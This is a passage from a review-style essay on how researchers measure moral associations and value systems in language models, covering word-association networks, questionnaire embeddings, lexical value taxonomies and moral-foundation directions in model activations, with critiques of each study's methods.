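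The standard data come from the Small World of Words, a project that collects people's word associations online. In the English part, 100 people saw each of more than 12,000 cues and gave up to three responses. About half of the participants were from the United States. The project has also covered Dutch, Chinese and the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay, and *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (2026) adds 5,877 German cues. The German associations were better than standard models trained on text at predicting how related people judge two words to be. People's associations evidently contain information that is hard to get from text, perhaps because people have also seen and smelt the things they name. A language model learns its associations from text, so they may not have the same advantage.

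Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral association graph*, used the human data to measure how morally charged a word is. For a cue c, their score is

MAG(c) = responses to c that are in a moral dictionary / all responses to c

If 60 of the 300 responses people give to "cigarette" are words such as "bad" or "killer", its score is 0.2. The scores were better than every alternative tested except GPT-4 at predicting how strongly people in the World Values Survey moralise issues such as abortion. "Evil" and "holy" count equally, so the score doesn't show whether people approve of something.

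Ramezani and Xu also extracted keywords to explain why people moralise a topic. For "cigarette", the keywords from word associations included "cancer", "unhealthy", "dirty" and "stink". The nearest neighbours in word2vec were mostly misspellings, slang and brands, such as "cigarrette", "ciggies" and "marlboros". These words can replace "cigarette" in a sentence, but they don't explain why people object to smoking.

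### Giving Llama the test

Xiang and colleagues gave the task to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained as an assistant. They prompted it with the instructions people had received, which asked for the first three words that came to mind. They ran each of the roughly 12,000 cues 100 times, using 100 runs of one model in place of 100 people.

A model tends to repeat itself when it gets the same prompt repeatedly. To counter this, Xiang and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Raising the temperature from 1 to T changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to its T-th root. Suppose "help" has a probability of 90% and "charity" 10% at temperature 1, a ratio of 9. At temperature 2.1, the ratio falls to about 2.8, so "help" gets 74% and "charity" 26%.

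They chose a temperature of 2.1 after measuring the variety and reliability of the model's responses to 400 random cues. Variety was the number of different words the model produced, and reliability was how well the strengths of the associations agreed when the responses to each cue were split into two halves. As the temperature rose, variety increased and reliability fell, and both came closer to the human figures.

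In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) found that raising the temperature made Llama's responses more varied but less typical of people. They gave 490 cues to the same Llama model at four temperatures and looked at the first response in each run. People gave an average of 38.4 different first responses per cue, while Llama gave 6.8 at temperature 1 and 27.5 at temperature 2. On a scale where higher scores mean that more people gave the same answer, the human average was 1.67, and Llama fell from 1.81 to 1.00. Rodriguez and colleagues think temperature 1 probably reflects the probabilities a model learned. Xiang and colleagues used 2.1 to make Llama's responses resemble those of a crowd, so their network represents a flattened version of its associations.

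The researchers checked the result on 279 cues from a moral dictionary. Llama's most frequent response to a cue was almost always a word that people had also given, as were just under 80% of its ten most frequent responses. A list of word2vec neighbours did noticeably worse, especially for the first few words. The test is lenient, since 100 people produce dozens of different responses and the model only has to match one of them. The word2vec vectors also came from a separate program trained on news, so the comparison doesn't show whether Llama's associations add anything to its own embeddings.

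### How moral scores spread through the network

The network itself contains no moral scores. Xiang and colleagues took these from the Moral Foundations Dictionary, 626 of whose words were among the cues. For each of the five foundations, a word in the dictionary starts at +1 if it names a virtue, −1 if it names a vice and 0 if it is unrelated. All other words start at 0. The scores then spread along the links:

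F(t+1) = αSF(t) + (1 − α)F(0)

F(t) is a table with one row per word and one column per foundation, and it holds the scores after t steps. F(0) holds the starting scores. The number α, between 0 and 1, determines how much of a word's new score comes from its neighbours and how much from its own starting score. S contains the strengths of the links after an adjustment for how well connected each word is. If W(i, j) is the strength of the association between words i and j, and D(i) is the sum of all the strengths in row i, then

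S(i, j) = W(i, j) / √(D(i) D(j))

Xiang and colleagues mention "mother" and "life", which are connected through "birth". Suppose the network contains only these three words, with invented strengths of 36 between "mother" and "birth" and 64 between "birth" and "life". The row sums are 36 for "mother", 100 for "birth" and 64 for "life". The adjusted strength is 36/√(36 × 100) = 0.6 between "mother" and "birth", and 64/√(100 × 64) = 0.8 between "birth" and "life".

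Take only the column for care, with "mother" starting at 1 and the others at 0, and let α be 0.75. After one step:

- "Mother" has no neighbour with a score yet and keeps a quarter of its starting score, which gives 0.25 × 1 = 0.25.
- "Birth" receives 0.75 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.45 from "mother".
- "Life" stays at 0, because its only neighbour, "birth", started at 0.

In the second step, "life" receives 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.27 through "birth", though it has no direct link to "mother". After many steps the scores settle at 0.37 for "mother", 0.26 for "birth" and 0.15 for "life". Including indirect associations is the main difference from Ramezani and Xu's method, which uses only the direct responses to a cue.

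With α at 0.9, the scores settle at 0.25, 0.28 and 0.20. "Birth" now outscores "mother", the only word with a nonzero starting score, because "birth" has the strongest links. As α approaches 1, the scores approach the ratio of the square roots of the row sums, 6 : 10 : 8, and the starting scores no longer affect the order. In the full network, virtues and vices partly cancel out, but a word can still get an extreme score because it is a hub among words of one kind, even if nobody considers it especially good or bad.

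Xiang and colleagues chose α separately for the two networks by testing which value best matched human-based scores for 277 words. Their main text gives the best values as 0.75 for the human network and 0.9 for Llama's. They explain the higher value by noting that Llama's network has about half as many links, so moral information spreads less easily through it. But their appendix swaps the two values, and if the appendix is right, this explanation fails. They found that the results change little over a wide range of α, so the mix-up probably matters more for the explanation than for the scores.

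### Agreement with human-based scores

To validate the spread scores, Xiang and colleagues compared them with the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary. Its creators asked several hundred people to highlight passages in news articles that expressed a given moral foundation. For each word, the dictionary lists the probability that people highlighted it for a foundation and the average sentiment of the highlighted passages, which a program computed from their wording on a scale from −1 to 1. The comparison used values from −1 to 1, presumably these averages, which reflect human judgement less directly than moral ratings of each word would.

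The table shows rank correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The local method is that of Ramezani and Xu, with their own figures.

| Foundation | Local method, human associations | Spread scores, human network | Spread scores, Llama's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Sanctity | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Fairness | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Authority | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
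| Loyalty | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Xiang and colleagues print the local method's original figures for authority and loyalty with the two swapped. With the original figures, spreading the scores improves the match for four foundations but clearly worsens it for authority.

The overall gain from 0.20 to 0.28 is also hard to interpret because the two methods were probably compared with different targets. Ramezani and Xu compared an unsigned score, the share of moral words among the responses, with the dictionary's probabilities. Xiang and colleagues compared signed scores with signed values but seem to have reused the earlier figures. Asking GPT-3.5 directly for moral scores also gave 0.20 overall, so the local method did no better on that measure.

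A correlation of 0.29 means that one ranking accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. The weak match doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in Llama, since the network of people's own associations did no better. The cause may be the dictionary, which reflects the news of late 2016 and early 2017, or the way the scores spread. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Llama's network matches the dictionary slightly better than the human network does because both the model and the dictionary are based on text, while people also draw on other experience. Whatever the reason, the correlations can't show that Llama's network represents human moral associations better than the human network does.

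### The best and worst concepts

For an overall ranking, Xiang and colleagues added up each word's five scores and rescaled the sums. These are the ten concepts at each end:

| | Most negative, people | Most negative, Llama | Most positive, people | Most positive, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disgusting | betrayal | church | church |
| 2 | traitor | prejudice | religion | kindness |
| 3 | vomit | cheating | God | religion |
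| 4 | hurt | disgusting | priest | priest |
| 5 | dirty | discrimination | holy | prayer |
| 6 | pain | dishonest | religious | bible |
| 7 | bad | deception | catholic | faith |
| 8 | thief | dishonesty | kind | family |
| 9 | gross | racism | caring | compassion |
| 10 | sick | infidelity | worship | holy |

People's negative list has many words for bodily disgust and pain, while Llama's consists mostly of words for social wrongs. Xiang and colleagues interpret this as a systematic difference between sensory experience and patterns in text. However, "disgusting" is fourth on Llama's list, and "traitor" is second on the human one. The order within the human list means little, because all ten scores lie between −28 and −24. Llama's scores are further apart, from −43 for "betrayal" to −28 for "infidelity".

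The responses help explain the difference. For "vomit", people gave near-synonyms such as "puke" and "barf", while Llama gave causes and symptoms such as "nausea" and "stomach". For "prejudice", people's most frequent response was "pride", presumably because of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, followed by "racism", "black" and "race". Llama gave "bias", "racism", "discrimination" and "bigotry". Xiang and colleagues found that Llama's most negative abstract words often appear as top responses to one another. Negative scores spread back and forth within such a cluster, so "prejudice" can end up near the bottom because Llama has many closely linked words for it.

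The two positive lists look much more alike, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to a shared Western culture with a long Christian history. Part of the agreement probably comes from the dictionary that both networks start from. If it counts religious words as virtues of sanctity, words with many religious associations will score well in both. "Priest" came fourth in the human network even though "pedophile" was one of the most frequent responses that people gave and Llama didn't. A dictionary without religious words would probably produce quite different lists.

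Xiang and colleagues also list words whose scores have opposite signs in the two networks. "Abortion", "immigrant" and "capitalist" are negative for people and positive for Llama, and "plastic", "air" and "bees" are the reverse. Nearly all of these scores are close to zero on a scale that runs from about −43 to 62. "Abortion", for example, scores −0.45 in the human network and 1.5 in Llama's. The human network also gives "snob" a score of 1.15 and "Soviet" 2.27, and few readers would take these scores as evidence of American or British approval. Of the twelve differences, only the one for "politician", at −6.6 for people and 6.5 for Llama, looks large enough to matter to someone studying the model's outlook.

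### Emotion and concreteness

Xiang and colleagues then examined the responses to the 50 most negative concepts for each foundation. Across the foundations, they classed 67% to 72% of people's responses as emotional, but only 54% to 61% of Llama's. They conclude that the model's moral associations are more sterile than people's.

The measure doesn't quite support this. A response counted as emotional if it appeared in a lexicon of about 13,000 words that people had rated for how excited or calm each word made them feel. The lexicon includes calm and sleepy words, so the percentage partly measures how many responses are in a general word list. Llama also often responded with plurals such as "stereotypes" and "prejudices", which may not have matched because the lexicon lists words in their base forms. The ratings themselves are more mixed. Llama's responses were significantly less intense for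 sanctity (3.60 against 3.81) but more intense for authority (4.10 against 3.78), and did not differ significantly for the other three foundations.

The result for concreteness is firmer. People's responses were more concrete than Llama's for every moral foundation. Human raters had scored words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and Xiang and colleagues counted a response as concrete if its score was above 3.5. For fairness, 24% of people's responses were concrete, compared with 12% of Llama's. For sanctity, the figures were 40% and 33%.

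This may have little to do with morality. Rodriguez and colleagues found the same tendency with general vocabulary in three models. Both people and models answered abstract cues with more concrete words, but the shift was larger in people. Words such as "prejudice" and "betrayal" are abstract, so one would expect a gap even if the model has no unusual view of them. The high temperature is an unlikely cause, because changing the temperature had almost no effect on concreteness in that study.

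### From associations to values

The scores measure how closely a word is associated with the dictionary's vices, with disgust and pain mixed in. Even in the human network, they don't rank words by how wrong people think they are. "Vomit" is more negative than "thief" there. People find vomit disgusting, but they don't consider being sick morally worse than stealing. We shouldn't read Llama's list as a ranking of wrongness either.

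Even a clean version of the hierarchy would only rank concepts by evaluation, so it wouldn't show whether Llama would betray a friend to prevent an injury. When Wasson and colleagues made five models choose between wrongs, the pooled answers of four of them ranked disloyalty as the least serious. In Llama's associations, "betrayal" ranks first among the negative concepts. The comparison is loose, because the models and the wording differ and Llama's network links "betrayal" more to fairness than to loyalty, but it shows how much associations and judgements could differ.

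Word associations avoid the weaknesses of questionnaires described in the first section. They also let the model answer with any word, whereas many questionnaires allow only agreement or disagreement. This is an advantage for a first map of which concepts a model connects. Xiang and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that further work should link the associations to behaviour.

However, the advantage may be smaller than it seems. Llama's training as an assistant can shape its single-word responses as well as its opinions. People answered "racism" with "black" and "white", and "priest" with "pedophile", but none of these was among Llama's frequent responses. A model that has learned to avoid offensive output might suppress such words. Testing this would require comparing Llama with a version that hasn't had this training, which the study doesn't do.

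The prompt is also worded as if the model were a human participant, with a question about what words mean to "people like you and me", so Llama may be predicting what a person would say. As with the questionnaires, it could also have learned some of the answers in training, since the English data had been public since 2019 and Llama 3.1 was released in 2024. In either case, the network would describe values that Llama represents rather than values it holds.

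### Other models and languages

Later studies have extended the association test to other models and cultures, but none of those described here repeats the moral analysis. Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, had already published responses from Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Haiku to the same 12,000 or so cues, and used them to study gender stereotypes. Anyone could spread moral scores through these networks, but they would first need to know the sampling temperature, which Rodriguez and colleagues could not obtain and suspect was not the default of 1.

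Larger models pose a harder problem. In the study by Rodriguez and colleagues, Qwen2.5 32B gave only 1.4 different first responses per cue at temperature 1 and 2.6 at temperature 2. For "beach", people gave 30 different answers, with 47% saying "sand", while Qwen said "sand" every time. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical person and think its answers vary so little because of its size, though three models from different companies are too few to be sure. Raising the temperature to imitate a crowd, as Xiang and colleagues did with Llama, would hardly work with such a model. A network of its first responses would have very few links, so the moral scores would have few routes to spread along.

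One way around this is to read the model's probabilities instead of sampling its answers. In *From Word to World*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ranked words by the probability that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave them, then compared the rankings with people's associations for cues shared by four cultural groups. On a measure that gives more weight to people's most frequent associations, Llama's top 20 words covered 42.5% of the American associations, 35.9% of the British, 33.7% of the Australian and New Zealand ones and 24.0% of the Chinese. Qwen comes from a Chinese company, but it also matched Americans best (35.9%) and Chinese participants worst (24.1%). The English data come from far more Americans than people in other groups, so the American lists may be less noisy and easier to match. Still, a network from either model would probably reflect mainly American associations with moral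 concepts.

A study in another language would also need a moral dictionary in that language. Ramezani and Xu translated theirs into Dutch and Spanish with Google Translate, which doesn't distinguish the Spanish of Argentina and Uruguay from other kinds. Their method did worst for those two countries, and they suspect the translation was the cause. In a network where every score starts from the dictionary, a mistranslated virtue would affect the scores of all the words around it.

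## Value systems built from survey items and from generated text

A network of word associations can give every concept a moral score, but it doesn't show which values go together and which compete. Psychologists describe this with a value system, a small set of broad values and the relations among them. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such a system by embedding the items of a questionnaire about human values. Ye and colleagues collected the values expressed in text generated by language models and built a new system from them.

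### The circle in people's answers

A refined version of Schwartz's theory has 19 values instead of ten. It splits universalism, for example, into concern for the vulnerable, protection of nature, and tolerance. The Revised Portrait Value Questionnaire measures each value with three items, 57 in all. One item describes a person who thinks it important "to form his/her views independently".

*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of result from survey answers. The first is a ranking of values. Across societies, people tend to put caring for those close to them near the top and dominance near the bottom. The second is a set of correlations between values. For example, people who rate self-direction highly tend to rate conformity low. The circle comes only from the correlations, so if everyone rated power one point higher, power would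 move up the ranking but the correlations and the circle would stay the same.

Researchers draw the circle using multidimensional scaling, which places the 19 values on a flat map so that strongly correlated values lie close together and negatively correlated ones far apart. In data from 49 cultural groups, the values form a rough circle in the order the theory predicts.

### Why opposed values look alike in embeddings

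Self-direction and conformity should correlate negatively, but the similarity between two sentence embeddings is rarely below zero. One reason is that all 57 items share wording about what is important to somebody, so their vectors have a large component in common. Pellert and colleagues remove this component with SQuID (Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials), which subtracts the average vector from each item's vector.

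In a toy questionnaire, each value is a vector whose first number stands for the shared wording. Self-direction is at (4, 1, 0), conformity at (4, −1, 0), power at (4, 0, 1) and universalism at (4, 0, −1). The cosine between self-direction and conformity is 15/17 = 0.88, although they are opposites. Subtracting the average vector, (4, 0, 0), moves self-direction to (0, 1, 0) and conformity to (0, −1, 0), so their cosine becomes −1. The cosine between self-direction and power falls from 0.94 to 0.

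Psychologists treat people's ratings in much the same way. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders*, for example, centres each person's answers on their own average, because some people give high ratings to everything. Pellert and colleagues compare each number in an embedding to one respondent's rating, and by that comparison SQuID performs the same centring.

Subtracting the average guarantees some negative correlations, whatever the texts are about, because the 19 value vectors, each an average of three items, then add up to zero. If the vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between two different values must be −1/18, or about −0.06. Evidence that two values conflict therefore has to come from which pairs end up furthest apart, since a negative correlation alone doesn't show it.

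As with "justice" and "injustice", centring doesn't separate opposites that share a subject. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) embedded 50 items from a personality questionnaire. Pairs that measured the same trait in opposite directions, which people answer in opposite ways, had an average similarity of 0.58, almost the same as the 0.57 for pairs about different traits. Subtracting one common vector would probably lower both averages by similar amounts.

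Schwartz's questionnaire avoids most of this problem. None of its items describes obeying rules as unimportant. The opposite of conformity is self-direction, which covers different subjects, such as forming one's own views. This makes the circle easier to recover but changes what the distances mean. Power and universalism are far apart in people's answers because those who care about one tend to care less about the other, whereas they may be far apart in the embeddings because sentences about wealth have little in common with sentences about protecting nature.

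### How closely the embeddings match people

Pellert and colleagues tried five embedding models and got the best results from Linq-Embed-Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first checked how consistent the three items for each value are with one another, using Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure that is close to 1 when items vary together. The average alpha was 0.77 for the embeddings, 0.70 for people and −0.05 for random vectors. The highest score, 0.92, was for the value of protecting nature, presumably because its three items use similar words.

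They then compared the values with each other. Across the 171 pairs that nineteen values make, the similarities in the embeddings correlated with those in the human data at 0.74. Pairs with more similar wording therefore tend to be the ones people rate alike, and a straight-line fit explains 55% of the variance in the human figures (0.74 squared). The negative signs don't affect the correlation, since adding a constant to every similarity would leave it unchanged.

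Multidimensional scaling of the embeddings also produced a rough circle, with the three kinds of universalism close together and the two kinds of power roughly opposite. Such a map has no fixed orientation, so Pellert and colleagues rotated it to fit the human map as well as possible and then compared the two sets of coordinates. The similarity was 0.88 for the first dimension and 0.82 for the second, so only the first reached 0.85, where "fair" similarity begins by the convention they cite.

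The other models scored lower. Google's Gemini embeddings scored 0.72 and 0.78, and the remaining three each scored below 0.6 on at least one dimension. A model that other researchers had trained specifically on personality questionnaires did worst overall. Pellert and colleagues' conclusion that embeddings can perform on par with human data is fair for internal consistency, but the map depends heavily on the model, and even the best one leaves 45% of the variance between values unexplained.

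SQuID also greatly widened the range of correlations for three personality questionnaires. This is weaker evidence, because subtracting the average tends to widen the range anyway, and the test doesn't measure whether the right pairs became negative.

### Whose values the circle describes

Psychologists have developed and tested these questionnaires since the 1980s, choosing items to measure the values that a theory distinguishes. Yanitski and Westbury describe the wording of a scale as a designed proposal about what it measures. When an embedding model places two items about tolerance together, it recovers a decision made by the psychologists who wrote the questionnaire.

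The match with people's answers provides additional information, because respondents could have answered in ways the wording didn't predict. Yanitski and Westbury review a study of workplace surveys in which similarity of wording explained 47% to 79% of the variance in how answers correlated. In a Japanese study they describe, however, insomnia and physical symptoms formed one group in patients' answers but not in the embeddings. The two probably occur together in people without being described in similar terms.

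Neither source of structure is the embedding model's own outlook, because the model doesn't answer the questionnaire and the method therefore doesn't measure whether it favours power or universalism. Like other well-known questionnaires, this one may have been in the models' training data. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since they gave the models at most the standard instructions. Even without memorisation, the circle shows that a model represents how human values relate, but it doesn't rank them by priority.

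### The lexical hypothesis and ValueLex

The second approach tries to avoid borrowing a theory of human values by relying on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that communities develop words for the things that matter to them. Psychologists have used this idea to study personality for about a century. They collect descriptive words from dictionaries, ask people how well each word describes them, and look for groups of words that receive similar answers. Schwartz instead derived his values from ideas about human nature and the needs of social life.

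Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, used a method called ValueLex to apply the lexical hypothesis to language models. They used 15 prompts to ask more than 30 models to list words for their values, and created 525 "respondents" from these models by varying the settings that control randomness. The respondents produced 43,884 words, which were reduced to 197 different terms. Grouping words that often appeared in the same responses produced a system of three broad values: competence, character and integrity.

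The hypothesis is harder to justify for models than for people. A community coins words such as "fairness" because its members need them, but a model learns words that already exist, so the existence of a word reflects what mattered to people. The model's choice of words could reflect the model itself, and that choice depends on training. In an example from Biedma and colleagues, a LLaMA model that had not been trained as an assistant listed "Family", "Happiness", "Money" and "Faith". Tulu 2, which had been trained as an assistant, listed "Confidentiality", "Competence" and "Objectivity". The second list describes qualities expected of an assistant, and a model could produce it without those values having much effect on its other answers.

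Ye and colleagues argue that ValueLex's direct questions invite answers that sound good, and that the words it collected included none close enough to achievement, self-direction or hedonism. They also argue that changing a model's randomness settings doesn't change its values, and that two words may appear in the same list even if the values they name don't go together. To test this last point, they matched the ValueLex words to Schwartz's ten values and found that the resulting correlations mostly contradicted his circular arrangement of those values.

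The first two criticisms are convincing. The test is less so, because it assumes that models' values should follow Schwartz's circle. Ye and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that a system designed for humans may not fit models. If they are right, a departure from the circle could be a real finding about models rather than an error.

### From generated text to five factors

Ye and colleagues call their own method the Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach (GPLA). It has five steps:

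1. A language model extracts short statements that express values from text that other models have generated. One example is "Belief in following one's heart and pursuing joyful projects".
2. A second model names the values behind each statement. Together with the words from ValueLex, this gave 127,407 mentions of values.
3. A filter removes near-duplicates and keeps the more frequent of two overlapping terms, which left 123 values.
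4. The researchers put 123 questions, one written for each value, to 693 subjects. A further model scores the answers for all the values. The subjects are 33 models, each run with 21 different profiling prompts that tell it what to care about.
5. Principal component analysis finds groups of values whose scores rise and fall together across the subjects.

Unlike ValueLex, GPLA mostly avoids asking models to name their values. The questions ask for advice, along the lines of whether to choose a career one loves or one that pays well. The analysis produced five factors:

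| Factor | Some of its values, with loadings | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | equity (0.89), empathy (0.89), justice (0.75), honesty (0.50) | 0.96 |
| Risk-taking | challenge (0.81), boldness (0.80), stability (−0.70) | 0.92 |
| Rule-following | realism (0.71), order (0.69), responsibility (0.68) | 0.84 |
| Self-competence | confidence (0.60), impact (0.53), achievement (0.46) | 0.76 |
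| Rationality | objectivity (0.71), logic (0.62), neutrality (0.52) | 0.72 |

Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with one another and negatively with risk-taking. The social responsibility factor contains more than 40 values, including knowledge and accuracy, while the rationality factor contains only four.

### What a factor loading measures

A loading measures how closely a value's scores follow the factor from one subject to the next. It doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so the loadings in the table don't show that equity ranks above justice or justice above honesty.

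Suppose three subjects score −1, 0 and 1 on the social responsibility factor. Their scores for equity are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and for honesty 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Equity rises linearly with the factor, so its loading is 1. Honesty has no linear relationship with the factor, so its loading is 0, even though every subject scored far higher on honesty than on equity.

The problem is worst for the values that models hold most firmly. Factor analysis finds the values on which subjects differ, so a value they all share can disappear from the system. If every subject gave honesty the same high score, for example, honesty would not belong to any factor. The loadings therefore give something close to a taxonomy.

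A ranking would have to come from the scores themselves, because the later analysis discards their levels. Ye and colleagues checked whether each model's pattern of scores stays the same when the questions change. For 17 models without an assigned value, scores from two sets of questions correlated at 0.87 on average, but at only 0.19 for one early Mistral model. Such a pattern could show which values a model's answers support most, but not which value the model gives up when values conflict. Other researchers therefore force models to rank competing value statements.

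### Tests against Schwartz's values

Ye and colleagues compared their five factors with Schwartz's values in three tests. The first, confirmatory factor analysis, checks how well a proposed grouping accounts for the correlations in the data. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect, the five factors scored 0.68. Schwartz's values scored 0.56 when grouped into four broad types and 0.23 when kept as ten. Researchers usually look for at least 0.90, so all three fit poorly. The five factors did slightly worse than Schwartz's values on another index, which measures error (0.12 against 0.10 and 0.11).

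The comparison also favours the new system because Ye and colleagues had already removed values that did not load clearly on its factors. For Schwartz's system, they used an embedding model to assign each remaining value to the nearest category, but terms such as "evidence-based" have no obvious place in that system.

In the second test, a simple classifier used models' value scores to predict which of two models was safer on a safety benchmark. It was right 87% of the time with the five factors, compared with 81% and 74% for the two versions of Schwartz's system. The results varied by 9 to 16 percentage points, so the advantage is uncertain. The value scores also came from answers to the benchmark's own prompts. A model that refuses to help with a crime will look both responsible and safe, so predicting safety from these scores is easier than predicting behaviour in a new situation.

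In the third test, the researchers trained a model towards a target score on each value, which they had derived from people's preferences between answers. The new system gave better results for harmlessness (−1.26 against −1.40) and almost the same for helpfulness (2.16 against 2.13). The target was 1 for every factor except risk-taking, where it was −1. Self-competence therefore had the maximum target, even though it counted against safety in the second test. Because every target was at the end of its scale, the targets don't establish which value should prevail when two conflict.

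### Frequency as a sign of priority

When two terms overlap, Ye and colleagues keep the more frequent one because "higher frequency signifies greater priority". The idea comes from research on human writing, where people who care about something tend to mention it more. GPLA uses this idea in a limited way, mostly to choose between similar labels, but the counts would be unreliable as a ranking of a model's values.

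The counts depend on the questions that produced the text. Nearly half of the 127,407 mentions came from a single collection, and another collection consisted of answers to prompts about AI safety. A different mix of collections would have given different frequencies from the same models. Frequency also misses values that rarely need stating. A surgeon may often talk about efficiency and never mention that patients should survive, even though she would sacrifice efficiency to keep a patient alive.

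### Prompted profiles as separate subjects

The 693 subjects are not independent, because they are 33 models each run with 21 profiling prompts. Seven of the models are different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, and the variety among the subjects comes largely from the prompts. Nineteen of the prompts correspond to Schwartz's 19 refined values. For example, one tells the model to answer as an assistant that wants an exciting life, and another as one that wants to obey all rules and laws. The remaining two prompts are a plain "helpful assistant" prompt and one about animal welfare. Only the 33 subjects given the plain prompt, under 5% of the total, answered without an assigned value.

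This undermines the claim that the factors are specific to language models. The analysis may largely have recovered differences that the prompts introduced. If 33 subjects are told to seek excitement and another 33 to obey rules, a factor that contrasts boldness with stability is to be expected. Risk-taking correlated at 0.58 with Schwartz's stimulation value and at −0.72 with his conformity value.

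Ye and colleagues took the prompts from Rozen and colleagues, who had used them to make models answer Schwartz's questionnaire as different people. Rozen and colleagues found that ordinary prompts did not produce a population with human-like values. When they told the models to emphasise one value at a time, the correlations among all the values closely matched Schwartz's circular arrangement of values. This shows that models represent the relationships between values well enough to play a consistent role. *Teaching Values to Machines* notes that this and similar studies did not examine whether the prompted values carry over to behaviour.

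*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared directions inside a model for the values it expresses unprompted with directions for the values it expresses on request. Only the part the two sets shared followed Schwartz's circle. This also suggests that a study based mainly on prompted profiles could recover the circle without capturing what is distinctive about a model's unprompted values.

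Without the profiles, there would be only 33 subjects, too few to sort 123 values reliably. The differences among unprompted models may also have little to do with values. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models without assigning them a character. A single component explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. It partly reflected how readily models attribute feelings and bodily experiences to themselves, and partly how far they give socially desirable answers. GPLA uses free text instead of rating scales, but a general habit of answering could produce a large factor there too. For example, a model that writes long, conscientious advice might score well on many of the 40 or so values under social responsibility.

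### Models as judges

In GPLA, models extract the statements, name the values and score the answers. They do each task fairly well by human standards. In an earlier evaluation, three annotators unanimously approved 91% of the values the naming model generated. The scoring model agreed with psychologists about 90% of the time on values it was not trained on.

For factor analysis, however, the kind of error in the remaining 10% matters. Random errors would weaken the correlations between values, but systematic errors could create them. If the scoring model treats equity and empathy as nearly the same, it will raise both scores whenever an answer expresses either, and the two values will load on the same factor even if the subjects don't connect them. The factors would then describe how the scoring model classifies value words. Pellert and colleagues found this kind of structure by embedding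 questionnaire items, which requires no information about the subjects.

Researchers could test for this by repeating the scoring with unrelated models, or by giving each value to a different group of human raters. The benchmark *Value Portrait* relies less on judges. People rated how closely each of its items resembled their own thoughts, and the researchers linked the items to values using those people's scores on a separate measure of values. Across 44 models, benevolence, security and self-direction ranked above tradition, power and achievement. These results show how strongly models favour some values over others, which factor loadings can't show.

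## Moral foundations as directions inside the model

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that moral concerns fall into two groups. Care and fairness are called individualizing foundations because they protect individuals. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are called binding foundations because they hold groups together. Researchers who include liberty count it as individualizing. If a model's activations contain one direction per foundation, researchers can check whether the directions fall into the same two groups. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison with different models, texts and methods.

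### Directions from short moral scenes

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues derived their directions from vignettes, one-sentence scenes such as a girl laughing at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. They took a published set and had a language model write more, which gave them over 200 for each of five foundations and a similar number about social norms. People who rated a sample found the generated scenes about as wrong as the originals (3.31 and 3.45 on a five-point scale).

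At each layer, Yu and colleagues subtracted the mean activation for the social-norm vignettes from the mean activation for one foundation's vignettes. This should remove whatever the model represents about people's behaviour in general and leave what is particular to, say, care. They did this for seven base models, which only continue text, and for their instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained further as assistants. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have 7 to 70 billion parameters.

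They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. For example, they projected each post onto the care direction and compared the scores of care posts with those of non-moral baseline posts. They measured the separation between the two groups as the Wasserstein distance divided by the standard deviation within the groups. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the distribution of the other. If care posts average 12, baseline posts average 10, and both distributions have the same shape and a standard deviation of 5, the separation is 2/5 = 0.4.

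In the base models, the separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority had the highest median, 0.39, and loyalty the lowest, 0.24. At those medians, a random authority post scores higher than a random baseline post about 61% of the time, and a loyalty post about 56% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Yu and colleagues used the same posts to pick the layer with the largest separation for each figure, so the true values are probably a little lower. The directions carry over from invented scenes to real posts, but the separation is too weak to sort individual posts.

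The first version of the paper covered only two models and concluded that moral foundations become distinct in the final layers, where the raw distances rose sharply. The revised version points out that activations grow larger towards the end of a network, which increases every distance. Dividing the distances by the spread within the groups corrects for this.

### Collapse, isolation and integration

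Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained linear probes for six moral foundations, including liberty, on three base models from Ai2's OLMo family. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The probe learned from 32 of these pairs to tell moral sentences from neutral ones, and its weights, scaled to length 1, gave the foundation's direction.

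All six probes classified every test sentence correctly at their best layers. With only 16 test sentences per foundation, this mainly shows that the distinction is easy to detect. The task is also much easier than the one with Reddit posts, because the test sentences, unlike the posts, were written to differ in a single respect.

Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three ways in which the six directions could relate:

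- In collapse, they all point nearly the same way, with cosines close to 1. The model registers that a text is moral but not which concern is involved.
- In isolation, they are at right angles, with cosines close to 0. The model has six separate detectors and represents nothing that they have in common.
- In integration, the cosines lie in between, and their pattern reflects how the foundations are related.

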